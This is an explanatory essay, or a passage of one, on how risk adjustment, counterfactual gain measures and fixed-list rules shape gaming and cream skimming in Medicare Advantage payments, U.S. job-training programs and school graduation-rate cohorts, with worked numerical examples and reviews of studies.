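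CMS turns the score into a payment for 2027 in three more steps, with figures from its *Announcement of Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Advantage (MA) Capitation Rates* (2026). It first divides 1.894 by a normalization factor of 1.079, which allows for the rise in average scores since CMS set the weights, to get 1.755. It then cuts the result by 5.9%, to 1.652, a reduction meant to offset the extra diagnoses that private plans record. Finally, it multiplies by a base rate that depends on the plan's bid and on a ceiling for the county. The projected national average cost in traditional Medicare, $1,297.74 a month, is a reasonable approximation of that rate. With it, the insurer would receive about $2,140 a month for this man.

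For a man of the same age and status with none of these conditions, the same steps give about $710. An insurer that replaced the first man with the second would lose more than $1,400 a month in revenue, so it would gain only if its costs fell by more than that.

These weights are based on diagnoses from 2018 and spending from 2019, and CMS acknowledges that its models predict less accurately as they age. In January 2026 the agency proposed using newer cost data, but it dropped the change for 2027 after projecting almost no growth in payments under the proposal. HFMA, an association of health-care finance managers, reports that the update could still come in 2028 or later. CMS's *Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Risk Adjustment Implementation Information* (2026), a July memo to insurers, confirms that the 2024 version of the model stays in use.

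### The hundred people, adjusted

In the service with 100 people, suppose the record shows who belongs to the group of 80 and who to the group of 20, and the model correctly predicts a score of 8 for each person in the first group and 3 for each person in the second. Everyone then scores as expected, so the adjusted average is 0.

| What the service does | Plain average | Adjusted average |
|---|---|---|
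| Keeps everyone | 7.0 | 0 |
| Improves everyone's score by half a point | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| Drops the 20 | 8.0 | 0 |
| Neglects the 20 but keeps them enrolled | 6.8 | −0.2 |

With the adjustment, the service no longer gains anything by dropping the 20 or by refusing them at the start, while a real improvement counts in full. The adjustment also makes services comparable, since the equally good service with 50 of each kind also has an adjusted average of 0.

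However, risk adjustment removes the reward for dropping hard cases without adding a reward for keeping them. Dropping the 20 doesn't change the service's adjusted score, even though each of them loses a point. On a closed list, it would lower the score by 0.2. Neglecting people lowers the adjusted average only until they give up and leave, when it returns to 0.

An adjusted score of 0 also means only that a service does as well as the reference group did. If every service neglected people like the 20, analysts who refitted the model would find that such people typically score 2 and would expect no service to do better. Similarly, if traditional Medicare spends too little on some group of patients, a formula based on its spending will pay private plans too little for them.

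Now suppose that ten of the 20 would score 4 and the other ten would score 2, but their records look the same, so the model predicts 3 for all of them. Ten people score a point above the prediction and ten score a point below, so the adjusted average over all 100 is still 0. If the staff can tell the two groups apart and drop the ten who would score 2, the adjusted average rises to 10/90, or about 0.11.

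The same move would raise the plain average by about 0.56, from 7.0 to 7.56, so the adjustment has removed four-fifths of the reward. The remaining fifth goes to services that know more about their people than the record shows, and the people they drop are the worst off in the group.

### What the formula leaves out

Write $r_i = Y_i - \hat{Y}_i$ for the amount by which person $i$ does better or worse than expected, and $\bar{r}$ for its average over the $n$ people served. Dropping person $i$ changes the adjusted average by

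$$\frac{\bar{r} - r_i}{n-1},$$

which is positive whenever that person falls further below expectation than the rest of the group. The provider can't see $r_i$ in advance, but it can act on a guess. Selection therefore pays wherever the provider can predict what the formula leaves out. For an insurer, this means finding people whose costs will differ from the payments they bring.

This condition helps in judging the common complaint that risk-adjustment formulas predict badly. The current Medicare model explains only 12% to 19% of the variation in individual spending, depending on the group. But neither patients nor their insurers can usually foresee a fall or a burst appendix. Prediction errors from such events cancel out over a large membership and give insurers no reason to select. The American Academy of Actuaries, in a passage that CMS quotes, calls it "impossible and unnecessary to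 predict expenditures for individual risks". A formula that explains 15% of the variation could therefore leave insurers less to exploit than one that explains 60%.

The damaging errors are the ones that someone can predict. *Service-level Selection* (Park, Basu and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from the version of the formula that Medicare introduced in 2004, which had a single weight of 0.187 for breast, prostate, colorectal and some other cancers, whatever the stage. A patient with stage 1 cancer would probably cost less than the payment and one with stage 4 cancer more, and any doctor could tell the two apart.

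Geruso and Layton looked for errors of this kind in the formula for the Affordable Care Act markets. They took the insurance claims of about 12 million people in large employers' health plans, calculated what an insurer in those markets would have received for each person, and grouped people by which of 220 classes of drug they took. For most classes, average revenue was close to average cost, even where patients cost several times the ordinary premium. People on blood thinners, for example, were expensive but not unprofitable. For a few classes, revenue and cost differed widely. Women taking one class of infertility drugs, for example, cost much more than they brought in.

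These results support risk adjustment more than they undermine it, since the formula had removed the reward for avoiding most groups of expensive patients. But insurers can still look for the few groups that the formula underpays, and Geruso and Layton report that insurers made their drug coverage less attractive to those groups.

Selection can also cost the government money when no insurer arranges it. People who cost less than their risk scores predict join private plans more often than others do, a pattern MedPAC calls favorable selection. Some of them may rarely see a doctor and not mind a short list of approved ones. Favorable selection is projected to make the government overpay private plans by $57 billion in 2026.

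### Paying for incentives instead of predictions

If only some errors are harmful, the most accurate formula may not be the best one. The economists Jacob Glazer and Thomas McGuire developed this idea in 2000 and called it optimal risk adjustment. They proposed choosing payment weights based on the behavior they will produce, even if the weights no longer match average costs.

In their model, as Geruso and Layton summarize it, everyone is about equally likely to need physical care, but some people are more likely to need mental health care. Insurers must accept all applicants at the same price, but they can deter the costlier people by offering poor mental health coverage.

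An invented example shows how the weights work. Suppose half of all members are likely to need mental health care and cost $10,000 a year on average, while the other half cost $6,000. The only sign of which group a member belongs to is a past diagnosis, which appears in the records of three-quarters of the first group and one-quarter of the second. People with the diagnosis cost $9,000 on average and people without it cost $7,000, so a conventional formula pays those amounts.

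Each payment is correct on average for the people who share that record, but the insurer still has a reason to select. Someone likely to need mental health care brings in an average of 0.75 × $9,000 + 0.25 × $7,000 = $8,500, which is $1,500 less than they cost. Someone in the other half brings in $7,500, which is $1,500 more than they cost, so the insurer can still profit by offering bad mental health coverage.

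The optimal payments, $r_1$ with the diagnosis and $r_0$ without it, make the two halves equally profitable:

$$0.75\,r_1 + 0.25\,r_0 = 10{,}000, \qquad 0.25\,r_1 + 0.75\,r_0 = 6{,}000.$$

The solution is $r_1$ = $12,000 and $r_0$ = $4,000. Total spending is the same as before, but the formula, by design, overpays by $3,000 for each person with the diagnosis and underpays by $3,000 for everyone else. The extra payment compensates the insurer for members who need care but have no recorded diagnosis. An insurer that improves its mental health coverage can now break even on the people it attracts.

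The method has two weaknesses. First, it assumes that insurers can attract or repel people only through the care they offer. An insurer that could pick members by their records would now want everyone with the diagnosis, whether or not they needed care. Second, recording a diagnosis in the same example would raise the payment by $8,000 instead of $2,000, so an insurer would gain much more by recording one that a doctor had left out or that the patient did not have.

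The second problem gets worse as the clue gets weaker, because the gap between the two payments has to grow. The gap must equal the difference in cost between the two kinds of people, divided by the difference in how often they have the diagnosis. Here that is $4,000/0.5, or $8,000. If 55% of one half and 45% of the other had the diagnosis, the gap would have to be $40,000, and the insurer would have to pay the government $12,000 for each member without the diagnosis.

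Medicare hasn't gone this far. Park and colleagues write that the ultimate goal of risk adjustment is better incentives, not accuracy as such, but CMS still starts from an ordinary prediction of cost. It then adds some rules to improve incentives. No disease category may lower a payment, so that doctors have no reason to leave a diagnosis out, and recording the same condition several times doesn't raise the payment. CMS also excludes conditions that doctors diagnose or code inconsistently, such as osteoarthritis, and accepts that this can make the predictions worse.

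### Adjusting for people a program does not choose

Job-training programs have also used risk adjustment for scores. Under the Job Training Partnership Act, the main federal program for disadvantaged workers from 1982 to 1998, about 620 local agencies could earn bonuses if enough of their trainees found work at good wages. The Department of Labor offered a regression model that lowered the target for agencies with trainees who were harder to place or with weaker local economies. According to Barnow and Smith's *Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs* (2004), the Act's successor, the Workforce Investment Act, replaced the model in 2000 with targets that states negotiated with the department, although an advisory group of practitioners had recommended keeping it. States had complained about the burden of collecting the data, and officials wanted the new program to look different.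 Barnow and Smith expected the change to strengthen the incentive for cream skimming, because an agency that took harder cases would no longer automatically get a lower target.

They also suggest, in a footnote, that it might make more sense to adjust for the characteristics of the eligible population, "which the sites do not choose", than for those of the participants. An agency writes its own trainees' records and can look for people who seem harder to place than they are, so it can influence a target based on participants. It has no such influence over a target based on a census of poor and unemployed people in its area.

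On its own, though, the suggestion would again reward agencies for choosing easy cases. Suppose the 100 people are everyone eligible in one area, and the target is the 7.0 that the model predicts for them as a group. An agency that serves only the 80 averages 8.0 and beats its target by one point. It would have gained nothing if the target had been based on its participants.

The suggestion works much better if the outcome covers the same people as the target. If the agency leaves out the 20 but the outcome is averaged over all 100, the average is 6.8, which is 0.2 below target. This combines risk adjustment with a fixed list that the agency did not help write. It suits a program that serves most of the people eligible for it, such as a school district. It would have worked poorly for job training, because fewer than 5% of eligible people took part in a given year. A program that raised each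 trainee's earnings by $1,000 would have raised the average across everyone eligible by less than $50, and an ordinary change in the local economy could easily have hidden that.

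## The case for scoring the difference a service makes

Even an accurate risk-adjustment formula gives a service no reason to prefer the people it helps most. Of the two applicants described earlier, one would score 9 with or without the service, and the other would score 6 with it and 2 without it. If the formula correctly predicts the 9 and the 6, both applicants score as expected, although only the second benefits. A counterfactual baseline would credit the service with 4 points for the second applicant and none for the first.

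Economists who studied the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) made this case most fully. In *The Performance of Performance Standards*, Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002) treat the goal of job training as the gain in trainees' earnings over the years, $Y_1 - Y_0$, where $Y_1$ is what they earn with training and $Y_0$ is what they would earn without it. A training center rewarded for $Y_1$ can do well by enrolling people with a high $Y_0$, who would have found good jobs anyway.

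Such a reward can also lead a center to give people the wrong kind of help. In *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?*, Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011) imagine a center with two groups of clients and two services.

| | Measured score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, classroom training | 20 | 100 |
| Group A, job-search help | 40 | 40 |
| Group B, classroom training | 10 | 30 |
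| Group B, job-search help | 40 | 40 |

A center focused on gains gives group A classroom training and group B job-search help. If the groups are the same size, the average gain is 70 and the average score is 30. A center focused on its score gives everyone job-search help instead. It turns no one away, but its average score rises to 40 and the average gain falls to 40. Real training programs can face the same choice, because a good course may encourage people to continue studying, which lowers their earnings at first and raises them later.

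### A law that asked for gains and standards that measured levels

In the Act, Congress called training an investment and said that the basic measures of performance for adults were "the increases in employment and earnings and the reductions in welfare dependency" that resulted from taking part. According to Barnow and Smith, most of the people who designed the performance system were economists who wanted to maximize those gains.

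The standards they produced nevertheless measured levels. The first set covered the share of trainees who had a job when they left, the same share among welfare recipients, the average wage in those jobs and the cost of each placement. The Department of Labor wrongly believed that nearly all trainees were unemployed when they joined, and that their outcomes afterward would therefore show how much had changed. Even if nearly all had been unemployed, the change would have overstated the program's effect, because unemployed people often find work without a program.

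In 1988 the department added four measures of employment and earnings 13 weeks after trainees left, and two years later it dropped the measures taken on the day they left. It also dropped the cost standard, which many people thought was pushing agencies toward quick job-search help. The new measures covered later outcomes, but they still recorded levels of employment and earnings rather than the difference the services made.

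The program set aside 6% of its budget for bonuses to successful agencies and technical help to those that missed their targets. Heckman and colleagues report that a bonus could add as much as 20% to 30% to an agency's regular budget, and that the agency could spend it more freely than its other funds.

There were practical reasons to use levels. Managers need results soon enough to act on them, and estimating gains usually takes years. It also requires expensive analysts, whose methods other analysts may dispute. An agency can find out whether someone has a job by telephoning them. Using levels would do little harm if they rose and fell with gains.

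Whether outcome scores direct places to the right people depends on who gains most from the service. Heckman and colleagues work through the possibilities in their model of a training center. If everyone gained the same amount, choosing people with high outcomes would not reduce the total gain, though it would leave out those who were worst off. If the people with the best outcomes also gained the most, the score would direct places to the right people, but if they gained the least, it would direct places to the wrong ones.

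### Seven studies of whether levels can stand in for gains

Barnow and Smith list seven studies that compared measures of this kind with estimated gains: Gay and Borus (1980), Zornitsky and colleagues (1988), Friedlander (1988), Cragg (1997), Barnow (2000), Burghardt and Schochet (2001), and Heckman and colleagues (2002).

| Study | Program | How it estimated gains | Did better scores go with larger gains? |
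|---|---|---|---|
| Gay and Borus | Four programs of the 1960s | Matched comparison group | Not consistently |
| Zornitsky and colleagues | Home health aide training for welfare recipients | Random assignment | Yes, for earnings |
| Friedlander | Welfare-to-work programs in five places | Random assignment | Mostly for earnings, not for welfare savings |
| Cragg | JTPA | Change in earnings | No, the relationship was negative |
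| Barnow | JTPA | Random assignment | Weakly at best |
| Burghardt and Schochet | Job Corps | Random assignment | No |
| Heckman and colleagues | JTPA | Random assignment | No |

The most favorable result comes from an unusual program that trained similar people for a single in-demand occupation. Cragg's result is probably the weakest evidence against using levels, because he compared people's past work experience with the change in their earnings. Someone who has rarely worked has more room to improve, with or without training.

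Burghardt and Schochet's study comes closest to using a score as a funder would. The managers of Job Corps, a mostly residential program for disadvantaged young people, ranked its centers every year. The researchers compared centers ranked in the top third nationally for three years running with centers ranked in the bottom third. Over four years, young people at the top centers did not gain systematically more than those at the bottom centers.

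Barnow adjusted trainees' earnings and hours for their characteristics, a form of risk adjustment, and still found that they were at best weakly related to the gains from training. The adjusted figures compare trainees with other trainees, so they do not show how any of them would have done without training.

Two of the seven studies, Barnow's and that of Heckman and colleagues, used the National JTPA Study, a large experiment of the late 1980s. Its researchers tried to choose agencies at random, but so many refused that they settled for 16 agencies that volunteered. These agencies accepted applicants as usual, and a random draw then determined who could enter the program and who had to stay out for 18 months. Interviewers asked both groups about their jobs and earnings after about 18 months, and asked some people again after about 30 months.

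An experiment shows the average gain for a group but not the gain for any one person. Heckman and colleagues therefore sorted the adults into 43 overlapping groups by characteristics such as age, education and time since their last job, and estimated the gain in each group. About 40% of the people offered a place never enrolled, so the researchers divided each group's estimate by the share who enrolled. They checked whether groups that did better on four JTPA measures also gained more in earnings and employment over 18 and 30 months.

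Analyzing men and women separately gave 32 comparisons. Groups with better scores gained less in 20 of them, including 15 of the 16 for women. For example, each extra dollar in women's hourly wage on leaving the program was associated with a $578 smaller earnings gain over 18 months (*p* = 0.06). Among men, it was associated with a $465 larger gain, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.25). No measure explained more than about 12% of the variation in gains between groups. The researchers concluded that the measures had "essentially a zero correlation" with long-run gains.

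Noise partly explains the weak fit. Women who had last worked three to five months before the draw appeared to lose $7,677 over 30 months, with a standard error of $3,485. Errors that large would hide much of a real relationship, but they would not usually turn a strong positive one into 15 negative results out of 16. The study also cannot show whether the standards made staff work harder, because extra effort that raised everyone's gain by, say, $100 would have left the differences between groups unchanged.

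This finding weakens one argument against cream skimming, because if outcomes are unrelated to gains, a center that picks people with good outcomes gets about the same total gain as one that picks at random. Heckman and colleagues accept this and say that opposition to cream skimming in JTPA has to rest on fairness. But the finding also means that the government was paying bonuses for something unrelated to what the law required. Barnow and Smith (2016), in *Employment and Training Programs*, still found essentially no evidence that such outcome measures track gains.

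### Estimating what would have happened anyway

The simplest estimate of $Y_0$ is what the same person earned before the program, but people often enroll just after a setback. In 1978 the economist Orley Ashenfelter pointed out that trainees' average earnings fall in the period before they join, a pattern now called Ashenfelter's dip. Barnow and Smith explain that the average falls gradually because individuals lose their jobs suddenly but at different times. Many of them would have found work again without training.

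Suppose a woman who earned $5,000 a quarter loses her job and enrolls after a quarter with no earnings. Six months after the program she earns $4,600 a quarter, and without it she would have earned $4,500. A before-and-after comparison credits the program with $4,600 a quarter, although the program raised her earnings by only $100.

The Workforce Investment Act, which replaced JTPA, included a measure of this kind, comparing trainees' earnings in the six months after they left with their earnings in the six months before they joined. Heckman and colleagues call the resulting appearance of large effects "highly misleading". The measure also gives agencies a new reason to choose whom to serve, because they can raise their scores by enrolling people whose earnings are temporarily low. It may still be better than measuring only the level after the program. Gay and Borus found that before-and-after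 changes tracked gains much better than employment just after the program did, though not consistently.

A second approach is to compare trainees with similar people who did not take part. The two groups need to be alike in ways that records often miss, such as why they lost their jobs and how badly they want new ones.

Studies of the Workforce Investment Act show how much such estimates can differ. For workers who had lost their jobs, a team led by the economist Carolyn Heinrich found that taking part reduced earnings for about two years, then made almost no difference for men and added about $100 a quarter for women. Kevin Hollenbeck, studying Indiana, found gains of $410 in the third quarter after people left the program and $310 in the seventh.

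Barnow and Smith call this difference a puzzle. They suspect it comes from Hollenbeck's method more than from the state, because he found similar results elsewhere. He started measuring when people left the program, not when they joined, so he missed some of the time when training kept them from working. But his own later comparisons don't settle whether this explains the gap. Researchers can respond to such a disagreement with more research, but in a performance system it could decide whether an agency received a bonus.

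Random assignment makes the groups comparable, but the results still take time to appear. In an experiment that began in late 1994, researchers randomly chose which eligible Job Corps applicants could enter the program. Those offered a place earned $270 less than the control group in 1995 and $179 less in 1996, while many of them were still in training, then $173 more in 1997 and $218 more in 1998. A bonus based on the first two years would have penalized centers for teaching people instead of sending them straight to work. Even a bonus based on all four years would have missed that the advantage later faded and that the program, at about $16,500 per participant, cost society more than it returned.

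The experiment also shows that $Y_0$ is rarely the outcome with no help at all. About 72% of the control group enrolled in some other education or training within four years. A funder deciding whether to keep a program should want to know how much it adds to what people could get elsewhere. But ranking centers by this difference can be unfair, because a center near a good community college will show a smaller gain than an equally good center with no college nearby.

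### Randomizing a small share of clients

Barnow and Smith proposed making random assignment a routine part of the program. Each year, a modest fraction of clients would receive only low-intensity services, such as job-search help and labor market information. Everyone else would remain eligible for the full range of services, including training. The program already recorded clients' later earnings, and the difference in earnings between the two groups would become the performance score.

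Nobody would have to go without help, and a computer system that assigns clients to services could make the draw without caseworkers seeing it. The score would measure the gain from intensive services over light ones, so an agency would get no credit for good job-search help that both groups receive.

The main obstacle is the number of clients. If $n_1$ people receive full services, $n_0$ receive light ones, and individual earnings have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the standard error of the estimated gain is

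$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_0}}.$$

Suppose $\sigma$ is $10,000 a year and a local agency has 1,000 clients, 100 of whom receive light services. The standard error is then about $1,050. An agency that raised earnings by $1,000 could easily appear to have lowered them, and a useless agency could appear excellent. A state with 20,000 clients would have a standard error of about $240. Barnow and Smith therefore thought the scheme might work only for whole states, or for averages over several years. Five years of data would reduce the local agency's standard error to about $470, but its managers might have left by then.

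Later experiments suggest that agencies will accept a small control group. Job Corps put only about 7% of applicants in its control group, so its centers did not need to recruit many extra people to fill their places, and nearly every center took part. An experiment under the Workforce Investment Act also used a small control group, and 26 of 30 randomly chosen sites joined, whereas the JTPA researchers had been unable to recruit a random sample of sites. But these were one-time evaluations of whole programs, which are easier than scoring hundreds of agencies every year.

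If randomization was impossible, Barnow and Smith preferred to stop treating short-term earnings as a sign of efficiency. They would instead have scored agencies on whom they served and on things clients can judge for themselves, such as waiting times and courtesy. Congress adopted neither approach when it replaced the Workforce Investment Act in 2014, and kept the existing performance system with modest changes.

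### Average gain and total gain

A service scored on its clients' *average* gain could still raise its score by choosing whom to serve, even if every gain were estimated perfectly. In the service with 100 people, the 80 higher scorers gain 0.5 each and the 20 lower scorers gain 1.0 each.

| Whom the service helps | Average gain of those served | Total gain | Total gain divided by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
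| All 100 | 0.6 | 60 | 0.6 |
| Only the 80 | 0.5 | 40 | 0.4 |
| Only the 20 | 1.0 | 20 | 0.2 |

The service gets its best average by dropping the 80, even though this eliminates two-thirds of the good it was doing. This is the reverse of cream skimming, since the people it drops have the best outcomes. But it still rewards the service for choosing whom to serve, because the score rises while nobody is better off. Dropping anyone who gains less than the average raises the average, even if that person gains a great deal.

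The average has this flaw because the service controls how many people the total gain is divided by. Dividing by the number of people on a fixed list removes the flaw, as the last column shows. Dropping someone who benefits then lowers the score in proportion to that person's gain, just as it lowers the plain average outcome over a fixed list. Dropping someone the service harms raises the score, as it should. Such harm can occur in practice, as JTPA appears to have lowered the earnings of young men.

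The two fixed-list scores are closely related. For a list of $N$ people,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{list}} Y = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{list}} Y_0 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{served}} (Y_1 - Y_0).$$

The left side is the average outcome over the list, and the last term is the total gain divided by the list. They differ only by the average outcome the same people would have had without the service, which is 6.4 in the example. The service cannot change that number once the list is closed, so it has the same reason to keep people under either score. The counterfactual baseline adds a fair comparison between services whose lists contain different kinds of people.

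Combining the two remedies also makes a fixed list of everyone eligible more practical for job training. Programs serve so few of the people on the list that changes in the local economy could otherwise hide the effect. With routine randomization, both groups of clients live in the same local economy, so its ups and downs largely cancel out. The funder can multiply the estimated average gain by the number of people served and divide by the number eligible, without following everyone on the list. An agency that serves 5% of eligible people and raises their earnings by an average of $1,000 scores $50. If it serves only half as many and picks people who gain an average of $1,500, its average gain rises but its score falls to $37.50.

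When places are scarce, a total-gain score rightly rewards a service for choosing the people it can help most. If a service has room for only 20 of the 100 people, it produces a total gain of 20 by taking the lower scorers and 10 by taking 20 of the others. In the model by Heckman and colleagues, the ideal training center likewise chooses the people and services that produce the largest total gain, net of costs, within its budget.

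It is doubtful that staff could identify the people who would gain most from a service. Heckman and colleagues cite evidence that caseworkers predict people's outcomes reasonably well but their gains poorly. This makes a score based on gains harder to exploit than one based on outcomes, but it also means that well-meaning staff will not reliably give places to the people who would benefit most.

Not everyone would accept the largest total gain as the right goal, either. The Act directed agencies to serve people "who can benefit from, and are most in need of" training, and these may be different people. To estimate who gained, Heckman and colleagues also ranked the earnings in each experimental group and compared people at the same rank, assuming that each person would have held that rank with or without the program. Women in the bottom fifth of either group earned nothing over 18 months,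 so their estimated gain was zero, while for most of the other women it was about $800. A center rewarded only for gains in earnings would have had no reason to enroll those in the bottom fifth.

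## Can the party being scored decide who counts, and when?

If a service can edit a fixed list, the list won't stop it from benefiting by dropping people. Services often keep the list themselves. Job-training agencies opened and closed their own case files, schools record why each student left, and the people running a clinical trial may decide which patients to include in the analysis.

### Opening a case when a job turns up

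In the early years of JTPA, a local agency's most important score was the share of people who had a job on the day it closed their cases. The score left out anyone the agency had helped without enrolling, and anyone whose case was still open.

For about ten years, agencies had a lot of freedom over when to enroll people, and Barnow and Smith describe how some used it. An agency would help someone look for work without enrolling them. If the person found a job, the agency enrolled them, recorded a placement and closed the case in quick succession. Someone who didn't find a job was never enrolled, and so didn't count as a failure. Agencies also sent people to employers who might train them on the job, and enrolled only those an employer agreed to take.

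Suppose an agency helps two groups of 50 people, and half of each group finds work. If it enrolls everyone at the start, its employment rate is 50%. If it enrolls the first group at the start and people in the second only when they find a job, it records 50 jobs among 75 enrolled people, or 67%.

Researchers at 12 of the 16 agencies in the National JTPA Study interviewed people who had been randomly offered a place but never enrolled, and 53% of them had received services anyway. The agencies had referred 36% to employers for possible on-the-job training and had helped 20% with a job search. Since about 40% of the people offered a place never enrolled, roughly a fifth of those offered one got help without being counted. Not all of this was gaming, because most sites didn't enroll people until their first day of class or work. But it also complicates the experiment's estimates of gains per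 enrollee, which assumed that people who didn't enroll got nothing from the program.

### Waiting for good news

An agency could also avoid recording a failure by never closing the case. JTPA's predecessor had tried similar scores in its last years, and auditors found that some local programs kept people listed as enrolled for two or three years after last seeing them. The Department of Labor therefore required JTPA agencies to close a case after 90 days without services. Courty and Marschke (2003) explain in *Making Government Accountable* that the 90 days were a compromise. Training has no natural end date, and caseworkers needed some time to help people find jobs after a course.

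Agencies used the 90 days to get the highest score they could. Courty and Marschke studied when agencies in the National JTPA Study closed their cases. Closings peaked on the day services ended for people who had a job then, and at the 90-day limit for people who didn't. If someone found a job in between, the agency typically closed the case as soon as the job began. Waiting was risky because about a quarter of the people with a job at closing were no longer in it three months later.

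In a chapter of the book edited by Heckman and colleagues, Courty and Marschke estimate that this timing raised the employment rate from 47.0% to 58.3%. Some of the difference reflects real success, such as a job found five weeks after a course. But the agencies counted each person at the best moment in a 90-day window. If they had measured everyone on day 90, they would have counted the late successes but not the jobs people had already lost.

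The delays left each agency with jobless people whose cases were still open when the program year ended on June 30. In some states, an agency earned its bonus by meeting a target and got nothing extra for exceeding it. Suppose the target is that 64% of people whose cases are closed have jobs, and an agency has closed 200 cases and has 20 jobless people with open cases. If $J$ of the 200 had jobs, the agency can close up to $J/0.64 - 200$ of the jobless cases and still meet the target.

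| Jobs among the 200 | Rate so far | Jobless cases it closes in June | Final rate | Cases left for next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 75% | 20 | 68% | 0 |
| 134 | 67% | 9 | 64% | 11 |
| 120 | 60% | 20 | 55% | 0 |

The agency in the last row will miss its target anyway, so it records all its failures this year and carries none into the next. Similarly, real agencies that were far above or far below their targets closed jobless cases sooner at the end of the year.

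The original article, *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (2004), concluded that this strategic timing hurt the program's real goal. The agencies that did the most of it raised their trainees' earnings the least. That is weak evidence on its own, because a badly run agency might both manipulate dates and train people badly. However, agencies were also more likely to cut training short in June, and people who trained in June gained less than others. Bad management in general wouldn't explain why the problem got worse in one month, although the people who train in June may differ from the rest. Barnow and Smith call the apparent harm "surprisingly large".

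In 1990 the department stopped scoring agencies on the day they closed a case and began using measures taken over the following 13 weeks. Courty and Marschke surveyed the agencies in early 1994, and nine of the 11 administrators who answered this part said that case managers had begun keeping track of people until the follow-up period ended. One agency telephoned people in weeks 2, 6, 10 and 13, and another telephoned in week 10 and urged anyone out of work to find a job by week 13. Some paid for child care, transportation or clothes, or pressed employers to keep people on until the third month. These efforts probably did some good, but the agencies said they stopped contacting people once the period ended.

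### Counting from the first assessment

In 1992 the department required each agency to enroll people once it had assessed their skills and needs, and to count them toward its score once it had given them any substantive service, including help with a job search. An agency could no longer help people first and then enroll only those who succeeded.

The agency could still decide whom to assess. The Department of Labor's *Training and Employment Information Notice No. 31-92* explains that assessment came after an "initial screening for eligibility and suitability", in which the agency judged whether the program could benefit the applicant and whether to select them. The score left out anyone who got only an assessment, for whatever reason, so an agency could assess someone, decide that they were a bad prospect and stop there. But it had to begin the assessment within 45 days of finding an applicant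 eligible, or start again with a new application.

Selection at entry became much more visible after the Workforce Investment Act replaced the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) in 2000. The new system dropped the formula that had lowered targets for agencies with harder cases, and the Labor Department's Chicago office soon found that states were registering people at only half the JTPA rate. The office concluded from its survey, which Barnow and Smith quote, that local areas were "selective in whom they will be accountable for".

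In February 2002 GAO, the agency that audits federal programs for Congress, reported the same thing from every state it visited. In one state, local staff held meetings to decide whether to register particular people. In another, some areas had not registered a single laid-off worker, because the score compared people's new wages with their old ones. In GAO's example, a factory worker who earned $60,000 and takes a $30,000 job as a security guard counts as replacing 50% of the old wage, while a sales clerk who moves from one $25,000 job to another counts as replacing 100%.

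The fall by half overstates the gaming. The Chicago office thought start-up problems explained some of the fall, and the new program offered many services that people could use on their own without registering. Michigan provides better evidence that fear of the score contributed. When the state substantially reduced the penalties for missing targets, its local areas registered more people.

Local areas had also regained some control over when a case ended. In GAO's *Workforce Investment Act* (2005), one area counted people as having left when their services ended, while another waited until they found a job at acceptable wages. GAO asked the department to set a standard point of registration, and the department agreed.

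The current rules, in eCFR's *Performance Accountability Under Title I of the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act* (2016), are much tighter. Anyone who receives more than self-service or general information is a participant, and programs must count all participants. A person's exit date is the last day on which they received a service. The program has to wait 90 days to confirm this, then backdates the exit, so waiting no longer changes the date. The score depends on whether the person has a job in the second and fourth quarters after exit, measured mainly from the wage records that employers file with the state.

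The agency can still influence who is counted and when. It can leave someone it expects to do poorly to use the computers in the lobby, which doesn't make that person a participant. It can also postpone a participant's exit by providing one more service. Adult education programs don't count students who leave before completing 12 hours. Median earnings are measured only among participants who have a job, so the median can rise when the lowest-paid participants lose theirs. A separate employment rate would then fall, which limits the problem.

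### Students who leave the list

American high schools are scored on something close to a fixed cohort. NCDPI's *2025–26 Cohort Graduation Rate* (2026), from North Carolina's education department, explains the calculation for the students who began ninth grade in 2022–23. If $N$ students start, $I$ transfer in and $O$ leave for an approved reason, and $G$ of those on the final list graduate within four years, the rate is

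$$\frac{G}{N + I - O}.$$

In North Carolina, a school can remove a student from its graduation-rate cohort only if the student moves to another school that grants diplomas, emigrates, enters a prison or juvenile facility, or dies. A student who drops out stays in the denominator, so a school can't raise its rate by encouraging a weak student to quit, as it could if the rate covered only students still enrolled in twelfth grade.

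A school can raise its graduation rate by recording the wrong reason for a student's departure. If 80 of 100 students graduate and the school wrongly lists five of the other 20 as transfers, its rate goes from 80% to 84%. Some students do have to come off the list, since a school can't graduate a student who has moved to another country. But each approved reason gives schools a way to remove students who would have counted as failures, and the reasons vary by state. The Florida Department of Education's 2024–25 guide includes transfers to home education, after which the school is no longer accountable for whether the student finishes. The California Department of Education keeps students in the denominator if they leave without a diploma for adult education or a community college, a rule it bases on an audit by the federal Education Department's inspector general.

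The defense therefore depends largely on who checks the reasons for removing students from a cohort. The California Department of Education's *2025–26 Adjusted Cohort Graduation Rate Program Instrument* (2025) makes the state responsible for monitoring how districts remove students. In Michigan, districts could correct their own records until September 10, 2025. After that, according to Wayne RESA (2025), a regional education agency there, an outside auditor had to make any corrections, which needed supporting documents. Only auditors could change the record of a student who had left in an earlier school year.

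Such checks do find problems. One district's audit, reproduced in ProcurementExpress' *Finding 1177937 (2025-003)*, sampled three students and found that the district lacked the documents to justify taking two of them off the list. The auditors concluded that the school's published graduation rate would be too high. A sample of three gives little indication of the size of the error, and a missing form doesn't prove that a student dropped out. The auditors blamed the lack of a review process and didn't allege intent to deceive. But careless records also raise the rate if schools take students off the list without proof.

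In England, a secondary school's published exam results cover the pupils on its roll on a single date in January of the exam year. A pupil who leaves in December doesn't count, even if the school taught them for more than four years. This makes the autumn before the exams a good time for off-rolling, the practice of easing pupils out for the school's benefit.

Edward Timpson's 2019 government review of school exclusion recommended making schools accountable for the results of pupils they exclude. But off-rolling, by Ofsted's definition, happens without a formal permanent exclusion. If the new accountability covered only formal exclusions, schools would have more reason to off-roll pupils instead.

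As a broader remedy, the research group FFT Education Datalab has proposed dividing responsibility for each pupil's results between schools according to how long the pupil spent at each. A pupil who leaves in December of the exam year has completed 13 of 15 terms, so the first school would still be responsible for 87% of the result and would gain little by removing the pupil then. The school that takes the pupil in would be responsible for only 13%, which gives it less reason to refuse. But a school would gain more by removing a pupil earlier, since it would be responsible for only 20% of the result if the pupil left after the first year.

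### When "everyone" has a definition

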